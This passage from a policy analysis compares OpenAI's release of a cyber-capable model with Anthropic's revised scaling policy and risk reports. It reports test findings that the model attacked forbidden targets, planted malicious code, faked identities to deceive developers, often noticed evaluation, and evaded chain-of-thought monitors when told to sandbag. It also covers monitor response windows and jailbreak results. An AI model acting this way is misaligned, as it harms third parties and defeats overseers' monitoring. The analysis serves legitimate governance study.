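| Smaller experimental runs | Held some back | Still held some back on 1 September |

Four days after restarting the large run, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model on 3 September.

### A partial halt

Under its framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards for that level. OpenAI did less than that, since Astra work that met the new controls continued throughout August. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company planned to "slow down" development until the right safeguards were in place, and believed the framework required this.

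One defense OpenAI could offer is that a model it "cannot rule out" as Critical is not yet Critical, so the duty to halt had not begun. But on that reading the duty would have had no effect, because OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were sufficient. A developer could always avoid a halt by leaving the classification open until its safeguards were ready.

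A better defence is that the new controls were the missing specification, so any work that met them could continue. This makes practical sense, because engineers cannot test safeguards on a model they may not run, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. But on 7 August the company was still "implementing" the controls, and on 18 August it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" them over the preceding weeks. Some Astra work probably continued while OpenAI was still writing the specification. Version 2 of the framework does not specify which work may continue, and it should if a complete halt is impractical.

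OpenAI has published parts of a Critical standard, and the parts that cover development are more concrete than the rest. The standard requires that one compromised workload cannot by itself open a path to the internet or to other internal networks. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) it produces, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. An outsider with access to the logs could check whether OpenAI had met these times. However, the model could keep acting for up to an hour, and although Astra needs much longer than that to develop a new attack,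 it could use one it already has well within that time.

OpenAI published two aims for deployment. Safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from attacking hardened systems with the model, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative. In a set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. These tests used deliberately difficult prompts and left out the filters that surround the model in normal use, so the remaining 8.5% is not the product's failure rate. OpenAI did not publish the results that would count as robust or rapid, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a refusal rate of 85% would have stopped the release.

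### How OpenAI classified the model

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model, describes its tests and safeguards. It classifies Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement.

Part of the cyber evidence came from benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of these flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but exploited a different one it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39% on it, compared with 5.5% for Sol, according to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. During that test, Astra also discovered and used two zero-days.

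The supervised trials are closer to what the threshold describes, a model that can attack hardened systems without human help. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, let it run up to 64 subagents, and offered no ideas of their own. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. In a separate trial on a hardened operating system, Astra found a way to get from an ordinary user account to full control of the system within 12 hours.

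Outside evidence supports a large jump in ability but does not fully show that Astra met the threshold. The security lab Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, including zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, while Sol solved 34. However, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. One browser and one operating system may also not count as the "many" hardened systems in the threshold. Given this doubt, OpenAI seems to have chosen the more cautious classification, which brought stricter safeguards. The label also had some benefit for OpenAI, since the launch post listed the perfect ExploitBench score among the model's achievements.

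Astra's help to defenders did not affect its classification, because the threshold concerns only what the model can do. After the trials, OpenAI asked Astra to write vulnerability reports and patches, and OpenAI sent the findings to the software's makers. This may well have made some software safer.

### Why OpenAI found the safeguards sufficient

OpenAI's formal reason for release was that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safeguards Report behind that judgment is internal, but OpenAI summarised it in the system card.

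OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards against malicious users. Astra refuses forbidden requests, a fast classifier flags conversations about cybersecurity or biology, and a second model examines those conversations and blocks dangerous answers. Accounts that look risky get stricter refusals. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that elicited help with developing exploits, and it says it put mitigations in place. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, even though they could see which layer had blocked each attempt. This is fairly strong evidence for the safeguards, because an ordinary attacker would see much less.

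The evidence about Astra acting on its own initiative is more mixed. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted easier, forbidden targets nearby. Sol attacked the forbidden targets in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. (The launch post gives 48% for Sol on what appears to be the same test.) But the UK government's AI Security Institute also tested Astra, simulating difficult hacking tests in which internet access seemed to be switched on by accident. Astra went after targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs, and its attacks included contributing malicious code to open-source projects and inventing identities to deceive their developers. With a more explicit ban on internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

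Nobody was harmed, and the institute noted that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, so it might behave better when the targets are real. The same suspicion makes good results harder to trust. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated the system card with a similar warning about its own alignment tests.

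Monitoring is meant to catch what alignment training misses, but Astra is also harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before and while it acts. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide this, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less than 11% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect a model that covertly underperformed. This hardly affects Astra's cybersecurity classification, which is already the highest. It matters more for self-improvement and biology, where lower scores kept Astra below the next threshold. OpenAI has reported no evidence that Astra hid its abilities in either area.

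OpenAI's monitoring of the public product also has gaps. It runs while the model works, so a harmful action can happen before the monitoring intervenes. Some API requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the system can raise an alert about them but cannot pause them.

OpenAI answered these concerns mainly by comparing Astra with Sol. It wrote that Astra was more likely to respect security and safety restrictions, and that this made the company confident in releasing it despite the decline in monitorability. The comparison is relevant but incomplete, because Astra is far better at hacking and could do more damage each time it misbehaved. A hypothetical model that misbehaves half as often but does four times the damage each time would cause twice the expected harm. Sol is also a weak benchmark because it took part in the breach that led OpenAI to tighten its controls, though OpenAI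 believes its production safeguards would have prevented that breach.

OpenAI also promised not to accept further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment holds in unfamiliar situations. It did not say what the limit is. If it had, this would be one of the few bounded commitments in its handling of Astra.

### Where defenders came in

OpenAI offered help to defenders as a reason, or as an aim, in the following passages.

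| Passage | Argument | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| End of OpenAI's 7 August post | Cyber-capable models should help defenders fix flaws before attackers find them | Public case only |
| OpenAI's 18 August post | Models will soon do most security work, including defence against other models | Plans for OpenAI's own safeguards |
| OpenAI's 1 September post | Helping defenders is central to safety | Access to advanced features |
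| OpenAI's launch post | The ability to find zero-days helps defenders patch them | Mainly the public case |
| OpenAI's system card, on cyber training | The rules should prevent misuse but allow useful defensive work | Which requests Astra refuses |
| System card, on Daybreak Blue | Defenders must fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them | Looser safeguards for vetted users |
| System card, on enforcement and trusted access | Automated checks may flag valuable defensive work | Expansion of access programmes |

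None of these passages, nor any of the seven points that OpenAI called the most important things to know about the safety of the launch, gives defensive benefits as a reason to accept a higher residual risk. OpenAI did not estimate how many attacks defenders would prevent or claim that the release would reduce attacks overall. It acknowledged in the launch post that the same abilities make weaknesses easier to exploit.

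The argument had the most practical effect through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted organisations. The standard version of Astra can review code for security flaws and patch them, but it refuses most requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit, a small working attack that shows a flaw is real. Defenders use these exploits to decide which flaws to fix first. Under Daybreak Blue, a setting with looser safeguards for vetted users, Astra completed 92% of proof-of-concept tasks in OpenAI's tests, up from 2.4%, and 76.9% of red-teaming tasks, up from 7.4%. On a separate test of advanced cyber requests, it fully completed only 3.5%, which OpenAI presented as a sign that the looser setting still had limits.

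At launch, OpenAI put safeguards ahead of defenders' needs, even though it expected them to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cyber features at first. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organisations in Daybreak would be the first to get the model itself, but they started with the full production safeguards, which OpenAI planned to loosen over the following weeks.

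Paying customers were to get the standard version within days. By the following week it was available in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* page for business customers. This order fits poorly with the idea of giving defenders a head start. An attacker who bypassed the safeguards in those first weeks could have had abilities that most defenders were still waiting for. Delaying the general release longer would have protected against that, but OpenAI relied on the safeguards instead.

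Most of the public pressure was for a faster release. TechRadar reported that many subscribers were unhappy to wait behind the Daybreak organisations, and that Altman apologised for the "messy rollout" within hours of the launch. He told them that OpenAI was working to get Astra to everyone as quickly as it could. Subscribers' impatience shows that even a delay of a few days strains a company's relations with paying customers, though it is not a safety argument.

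### What outsiders could verify

The access rules are the easiest part to check, because any customer can ask the standard version for a proof-of-concept exploit and see whether it refuses. The capability findings are partly checkable. Irregular and the AI Security Institute tested the model, but OpenAI published their results in its own document. Other researchers could run the public benchmarks, but OpenAI produced its headline scores without the production safeguards that apply to ordinary customers.

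The pauses are much harder to verify. OpenAI did not publish a list of the workloads it stopped, the computing power they used, or an outside auditor's confirmation, so an outsider could not distinguish a broad pause from one that spared the most valuable work. Its account is still plausible, and admitting that safety work had delayed its research at "great cost" was hardly in its commercial interest. Outsiders are equally unable to check the judgment that the safeguards were sufficient, because the full Safeguards Report is confidential. Some secrecy is justified because details of the filters would help attackers, but that reason does not cover the pass marks for the tests or whether anyone on the Safety Advisory Group disagreed.

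Outsiders may be able to check the defensive benefit later. OpenAI's completion rates show that Astra can do defensive tasks in a test, not that it has made software safer. A record of fixed flaws would be stronger evidence, but OpenAI is following normal practice by withholding the names of affected products while they may remain unpatched. Once the fixes are out, it could publish that record, including how long each fix took and whether attackers exploited the flaw before it was fixed.

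## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has a rule for weighing a model's benefits against its risks. Since February 2026, it has had to publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks it has identified. Anthropic added this requirement in the same rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy in which it dropped its promise to keep risks below acceptable levels, which had been the policy's main limit on risk.

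### What benefits could do before 2026

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) gave benefits as a reason to build powerful models safely. It expected dangerous models to be useful too, perhaps even for preventing catastrophes, so it wanted to enable their use with precautions. It grouped these precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which became stricter as models became more capable. If Anthropic could not meet the level a model required, it would pause training or delay release, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford the pause or delay.

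Benefits still had some influence on who got access. Anthropic could give a few vetted users access to a dangerous capability if it was inseparable from their beneficial use, such as cancer research that needs hazardous biology. In October 2024 Anthropic planned to judge such users on their trustworthiness and on "the beneficial nature of their use-case", whereas OpenAI's framework considers only trustworthiness.

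Improvements in society's defences against biological or cyber attacks could also lower the safeguards a model required, for example from ASL-3 to ASL-2. This rule counted defences that already existed, which are easier to verify than a forecast that defenders will benefit from a release. Anthropic excluded rivals' models from this assessment because a catastrophic risk from another company's model did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to pose one.

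Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company to keeping risks "below acceptable levels", and benefits had no role in deciding whether to deploy or withdraw a model. Anthropic could deploy a model if its abilities were well below the next threshold or if the required safeguards were in place. If even interim measures could not reduce the risk enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete its weights.

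Benefits had a role in designing the safeguards, however. Anthropic wrote that it had "weighed the risks and benefits of frontier model development" when it developed its standards. It did not show how, so nobody outside the company can tell whether any safeguard would otherwise have been stricter. It also did not define "acceptable". The promise bound Anthropic when it released a model, but the limit already reflected this weighing.

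Defensive uses also affected which capabilities had a threshold. For weapons of mass destruction, Anthropic required ASL-3 partly because it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to offset the danger. Anthropic set no threshold for cyber operations and promised only to keep assessing them. It held off partly because stricter safeguards might prove unnecessary, for example if defenders could use similar capabilities, and partly because it did not yet know where the threshold should be. OpenAI did set a cyber threshold, which applies however much patching defenders do.

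According to a footnote in version 2.2, if several interim safeguards met the safety criteria, Anthropic would choose the one that changed customers' experience least. Customer experience would therefore matter only in choosing among safeguards that already met the criteria.

### The emergency clause

In the 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that it could "envisage a substantial loosening" of the policy's restrictions in an extreme emergency. Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless the state was stopped, and AI would help with the defence. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments and would present its case publicly as far as possible.

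GovAI describes the emergency clause as a narrow reference to marginal risk, which it was. A marginal-risk argument requires only a dangerous rival, whose presence makes Anthropic's own contribution to the risk look small. The clause also required that AI help to stop the rival, so it was closer to a rule of self-defence.

Version 2.2 no longer included the defensive condition. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. The stated reason was that Anthropic would add little to that risk. Anthropic no longer had to consult governments first, but it would acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in arguing for regulation in the United States. OpenAI's comparable clause is stricter because it requires OpenAI to confirm the rival's conduct rigorously and keep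 its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Anthropic's promise to pause was therefore always conditional, as GovAI points out. But Anthropic put the promise in the opening summary and the condition in a footnote.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's reason for the 2026 rewrite is a collective-action problem, in which parties acting alone cannot achieve what they could together. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If one developer pauses to build better safeguards while the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and "advance the public benefit". A pause by one company could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough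 to prepare for.

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic described three circumstances that had made the old policy hard to keep. First, tests did not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the most capable models alone. The research organisation RAND judged SL5, its highest security standard, "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

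The collective-action argument depends on how much good a careful developer does by staying at the frontier. In an invented example, other developers create a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe. Anthropic's models would add 0.3 percentage points, but its safety research would cut the others' risk by 0.5 points. The total would be 1.8% with Anthropic and 2% without it, so Anthropic should continue. If the research cut the others' risk by only 0.1 points, the total with Anthropic would be 2.2%, and it should stop. Nobody knows the real figures, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in favoring the first estimate. Any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same calculation, and if they all do, none will pause.

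The argument from the collective-action problem also does not justify a standard as broad as Anthropic's. It supports counting safety research and influence on policy, because these may reduce the total risk. It gives no reason to accept a higher chance of catastrophe in return for new medicines or faster programming. A developer persuaded by the argument could have promised to proceed only when its participation did not raise the total risk. Anthropic instead aims to ensure that its models' benefits exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large", which allows it to count every kind of benefit. That standard may be defensible on other grounds.

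### Company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Only the industry-wide recommendations describe what Anthropic believes would keep catastrophic risk reliably low.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
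| Replacing the rare experts needed for novel chemical or biological weapons | Extend those safeguards to more uses, and share likely threats and policy proposals with policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security against state-level theft of the weights |
| Carrying out sabotage from a position of trust, for example inside an AI company | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
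| Automating AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, assess alignment, improve red-teaming and publish externally reviewed reports | Make strong arguments that neither state-backed users nor insiders could misuse the model catastrophically, and that the model itself is unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet its recommendations for non-novel weapons and for sabotage. It makes no such prediction for novel weapons and says it cannot guarantee the safety of models that automate AI research.

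Anthropic's recommendations for the industry all concern risk. A developer would have to argue that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely, and could not substitute an argument about benefits, such as curing diseases. Anthropic's own decisions, however, rest on weighing benefits against risks. Anthropic says the stricter industry test works only if everyone adopts it. That is a reason not to promise to meet the test alone, but it doesn't reduce the remaining risk.

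The table has no row for cyberattacks. Version 3 dropped even the continuing assessment. GovAI found no explanation for this but suggests Anthropic may have concluded that cyberattacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wondered whether Anthropic dropped it because the models would now pass every test. Anthropic's policy therefore had no cyber threshold when the company restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, in April 2026.

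The omission could also distort how Anthropic weighs benefits. A Risk Report must cover at least the threats in the table, and Anthropic may add others. If Anthropic did not add cyberattacks, it could count defenders' fixes to software flaws as a benefit without counting the attacks that the same ability makes possible.

### The risk-benefit determination

Anthropic must include a risk-benefit determination in each Risk Report and give its reasons if it finds the risks justified. The report covers all publicly available models, as well as internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research are significantly greater than those covered in earlier reports. Anthropic must make the determination for each model, but it may analyse similar models together.

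Anthropic's policy states that benefits count and requires the company to give reasons, which goes further than anything in OpenAI's framework and partly meets the test of being explicit. But it does not specify which benefits count, beyond describing them in the introduction as benefits "to the world". On that wording, Anthropic's revenue should not count for its own sake, though the research it pays for presumably could. Anthropic also has no rule against counting a defensive benefit twice, once in the risk estimate and again as a benefit.

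The policy requires more evidence about risks than about benefits. For risks, Anthropic must describe its threat models, test results, safeguards and how well those safeguards work, and it promises significant effort in investigating "the case for risk". There is no matching list for benefits. A report could meet the requirements with extensive evidence about risks and one unsupported paragraph about benefits. This imbalance has an advantage, because a safety policy should prioritize finding danger. But when a decision depends on comparing risks with benefits, a weak estimate of either makes the result unreliable.

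The policy also does not specify what happens if Anthropic concludes that a model does more harm than good. Under version 2.2, Anthropic was to withdraw a model or delete its weights if it failed to contain the risk. Now the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide on "any downstream deployment or development plans". They would presumably not keep selling a model after publicly reaching that conclusion. Anthropic also writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even where no specific commitment requires it. This states an intention but does not limit how much risk benefits may justify.

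Anthropic can release a model months before it publishes a determination that covers it, because it does not publish a Risk Report with each new model. When it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of the model's risks, but that analysis need not cover benefits. For example, a report published on 1 March may describe the company as it was on 30 January. If Anthropic released a model on 1 February and published its next report on 1 September, the public could wait seven months for the first determination that covered the model. By then, Anthropic would be judging a release it had already made, and customers would be relying on the model.

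Unlike a single decision at launch, regular reports let Anthropic check its predictions about a model's benefits. Before a release, it can only predict that the model will help defenders. Six months later, it could count the flaws defenders had fixed with the model and change its conclusion if there were few. The policy requires each report to review earlier changes in safeguards and some decisions about internal models, but it does not require Anthropic to check whether the predicted benefits appeared.

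### When competitors are part of the case

Anthropic must provide a separate analysis of benefits if it has determined that the risk from the whole industry's models is high and it justifies proceeding partly by citing marginal risk. In that case, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

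The analysis covers the benefits, "if any", of keeping existing models or advancing the frontier, including considerations related to Anthropic's mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. The collective-action argument depends on these last benefits, which are also among the hardest to verify. Nobody can observe how policy would have developed without Anthropic at the frontier, whereas a drop in successful break-ins would eventually show up in hospitals' records.

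If marginal risk plays "a major role", Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, in addition to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The trust is an outside body that appoints directors and that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

| Basis for going ahead | Required analysis of benefits | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits justify the risks, without a marginal-risk argument | General determination | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
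| Industry-wide risk is high, and marginal risk is a minor part of the case | General determination and separate benefits analysis | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Industry-wide risk is high, and marginal risk plays a major role | General determination and separate benefits analysis | The same two people, the board and the trust |

The stricter approval applies to arguments about competitors but not to arguments about benefits. Suppose Anthropic concluded in a report that a model carried a serious risk of catastrophe but would transform medicine, and did not mention competitors. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve that report on their own and would only have to inform the board and the trust afterwards. If they instead argued that a competitor's model was just as dangerous, they might need the consent of both. Requiring the same consent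 whenever benefits played a major role would close this gap.

The policy also does not specify who decides whether a role is major. Anthropic's subject-matter experts draft the report and the two executives review it, so they probably make that judgment first. An executive who wanted to avoid a vote could treat marginal risk as a supporting consideration and base the argument mainly on the benefits.

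### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic keeps a partial limit in an appendix on its competitors. It makes three commitments:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
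- **Competitors are careful.** If strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay if necessary.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

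The first two come closest to a bound in the current policy, because neither has an exception for benefits. If Anthropic had a clear lead and a highly capable model that could speed up vaccine research, it would still have to delay until it could argue the risk was contained.

But as Mowshowitz points out, none of the commitments covers a strong competitor with weak safety measures, which he considers the most likely situation. Anthropic rewrote the policy for this very case. If one company among five is careless, the second commitment no longer applies, because it depends on all of them. Under version 2.2, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and needed a reason to relax them. Now, as GovAI note, it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them only if others do or if it has a clear lead. Uncertainty therefore now favours going ahead, since the strict commitments do not apply when Anthropic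 cannot tell what its rivals are doing.

They also cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines in terms of automating AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress doubles, or seems about to, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that makes further acceleration likely. The ability to hack into thousands of hospitals would not by itself qualify a model.

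Anthropic has since made the second route harder to satisfy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), progress had to be double what it would have been without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 also requires it to be double the fastest sustained rate Anthropic observed before AI made significant contributions. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI research tools restore the old pace, that counts as a doubling under version 3.1 but not under version 3.4. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to capture runaway acceleration, which a steady pace would not show. This reason is sensible, but the revision also postpones the commitments and outside review that depend on the threshold.

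Some revisions have loosened the policy, but the threshold for novel weapons has been lowered, which makes the policy stricter. It once required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19 and now includes damage comparable to it.

### What outside reviewers examine

Anthropic must get an external review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and its public version is significantly redacted. In other cases, the trust can request a public or private review. Since April 2026, the trust has had to approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

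The external reviewers see the report with only legally necessary redactions, although Anthropic may divide its sections among several of them. They assess whether the report contains enough information to judge the risks, how strong its reasoning is, whether they disagree with its key claims, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. They also examine the redactions, including whether these balance Anthropic's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency. Anthropic does not explicitly ask them to judge how it weighs benefits against risks.

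A reviewer could still choose to discuss benefits, since the claim that benefits justify the risks is surely key to the report. But Anthropic selects reviewers for expertise in dangerous capabilities and in how tests can mislead, and they may have no special knowledge of how many software flaws hospitals fix or how much faster a laboratory develops a drug. The review may also come too late to influence the decision, because reviewers have 30 days to comment and the policy does not yet require them to finish before the board and the trust do.

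About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. It covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report contained a determination, but would not judge whether it was right.

Employees are another possible check. Anthropic used to guarantee that all staff with regular clearance could read the full report. In July 2026 it reduced that guarantee to at least 200 people, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. Other staff with regular clearance still receive a version with minimal redactions. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, but a weak argument about benefits would not obviously be a breach.

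### Criticism and defence of version 3

GovAI's first reaction to the rewrite was "rather negative", mainly because dropping the pause promise made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. GovAI became more positive after studying the details. It thinks Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly and offered more transparency, and it prefers the third option. It also values the reports on internal models and notes that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

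Their account gives one of the better arguments for the change, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could bring very costly safeguards or a pause. The rewrite reduces that incentive but creates a new one. If Anthropic may go ahead whenever benefits justify the risks, it can admit that a risk is large and still justify going ahead by overestimating the benefits, which is harder for outsiders to test than whether a model has crossed a threshold.

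Mowshowitz is harsher. He grants that such decisions always come down to weighing risks against benefits, but calls the formal version "another step towards in practice not letting risks stop you". He objects that nothing in the policy blocks a release and that Anthropic decides for itself whether its arguments are strong. In a companion post, he accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them in advance. The 2023 wording supports that reading, since Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to pause", but the company had also reserved the right to change the policy. Even Habryka considered the old version unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he wanted the company to answer for having made the promise.

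Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, argues that nobody knows enough about future AI to choose binding commitments wisely, according to Mowshowitz. Karnofsky also sees an advantage in reports that cannot block a release, because their authors have less reason to understate the danger. This is plausible for the risk estimates but less convincing for the determination, in which the same authors have to explain why the company was right to proceed.

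Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, concedes that the company misjudged how policy and coordination would develop. He defends the new commitments, saying they bring more verifiable transparency "on risks and mitigations", with third parties involved. The outside review does cover risks and mitigations, as he says, but not benefits.

GovAI suggests that Anthropic consider requiring board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of capability. Mowshowitz would require approval from both the board and the trust for any substantial increase in capability. Either change would restore a decision before release. Anthropic would also have to give the board the risk-benefit determination at that point, since the analysis it now publishes with a more capable model need only cover the risks.

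## The benefit determinations in Anthropic's 2026 Risk Reports

Anthropic has made two risk-benefit determinations under its new policy, one in February 2026 and one in August. Both times it concluded that the benefits of its AI work to society outweigh the risks, although between the two it raised its rating of one catastrophic risk and discovered that it had rated another too low.

### The February case

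Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 is about a hundred pages long, and some four of those pages concern benefits. Anthropic wrote that this part might become "more load-bearing" if risks rose. At the time it rated all four of the risks it covered as low or very low, so the benefits had little to outweigh. It claimed three kinds:

| Benefit | Anthropic's argument | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring especially beneficial uses | Extra effort in life sciences, education and healthcare brings good uses forward | Discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits; connectors to scientific literature, which over 10,000 scientists used in 28 days |
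| Making safety practices practical | A company that has to compete learns how to make precautions cheap enough for rivals to copy and governments to require | Methods for aligning models; published defences against jailbreaks and theft of weights |
| Informing the world | Building leading models gives the company first-hand knowledge and credibility | Reports on dangerous capabilities; data on AI and jobs; advice on export controls and Californian bills |

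The only figures are the discount and the number of scientists, and neither measures a result. Ten thousand scientists may have used a tool without discovering anything they would otherwise have missed.

Anthropic did restrict itself in one useful way, by focusing on its "differential impacts" beyond those of the industry as a whole. A programmer who saves an hour with Claude could probably have saved most of it with a rival's model, so little of that hour counts as a differential impact. Most of the benefits Anthropic claimed are the kinds its collective-action argument supports.

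These benefits come from Anthropic's being a frontier company, not from Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. A decision about one model requires a narrower comparison, between a world with that model and a world in which Anthropic withholds it but otherwise operates as usual. Withholding a single model for six months might only slightly reduce the company's credibility with policymakers.

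The broader comparison has some merit because a company loses its position at the frontier gradually. Each release might look dispensable when judged alone, yet a company that withheld them all would soon lose its place. But the broader comparison also gives every release the same justification, including an unusually dangerous one.

### The acceleration of rivals

Anthropic also weighed these benefits against the risk that building powerful models helps other developers build theirs sooner, without comparable safeguards. Those developers can train on Claude's outputs (distillation) or work out Anthropic's methods from leaks and from studying its models. Anthropic's commercial success also attracts investment to the industry, and its orders for computing power encourage suppliers to produce more.

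Anthropic did not decide whether this acceleration does more harm than good. Faster progress leaves less time to study models that are informative but not yet dangerous, and less time for governments to regulate. But it might also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. And if advanced AI arrives before computing hardware is most plentiful, later progress may be slower than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic called the issue a meaningful caveat to its low ratings.

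The effects of acceleration could determine whether the benefits outweigh the risks. If, in invented units, the direct risks amounted to 1 unit of harm, the benefits were worth 5, and acceleration could be worth anything from −20 to +20, the total would lie between −16 and +24. Knowing that the direct risks are low would hardly help to establish whether that total is positive. Anthropic could reach a favourable verdict only by assuming that acceleration does little net harm, and it made no argument for that assumption.

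Anthropic makes the determination in two sentences. It first repeats that the risks are low and that acceleration is hard to analyse. It then says it believes that development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to carry out "a number of potentially beneficial activities".

### Biology research and the strictness of filters

A benefit had more practical effect in another part of the February report, which covers novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's main protection against this misuse is a set of classifiers that screen conversations in real time and block dangerous ones. Anthropic had aimed them at known weapons and had not extended them to every use that might help a well-resourced team design a new one.

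Anthropic wrote that extending them that far could have "serious costs to society" by holding back beneficial research in the life sciences. It was not sure that any way of reducing the risk to very low levels would pass a cost-benefit test. Harmful and beneficial uses overlap heavily. In Anthropic's threat model, AI acts as a team of world-class experts who generate hypotheses, design agents and improve them, and a vaccine laboratory wants much the same help. A filter against new weapons can't rely on a list of known agents and techniques, so it would presumably block more innocent work than a filter against known weapons.

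The value of research therefore affected the strength of the protection before Anthropic reached any overall verdict. British safety regulators reason similarly about risks in their middle region, but they set a maximum level of risk above which this reasoning doesn't apply. Anthropic named no level of risk at which it would extend the filters regardless of the harm to research.

Without the wider filters, the low rating rested on the limits of the model's abilities, and the evidence for those limits was mixed:

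- On questions about the creative design of harmless biological agents, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.603, against 0.14 for people with PhDs.
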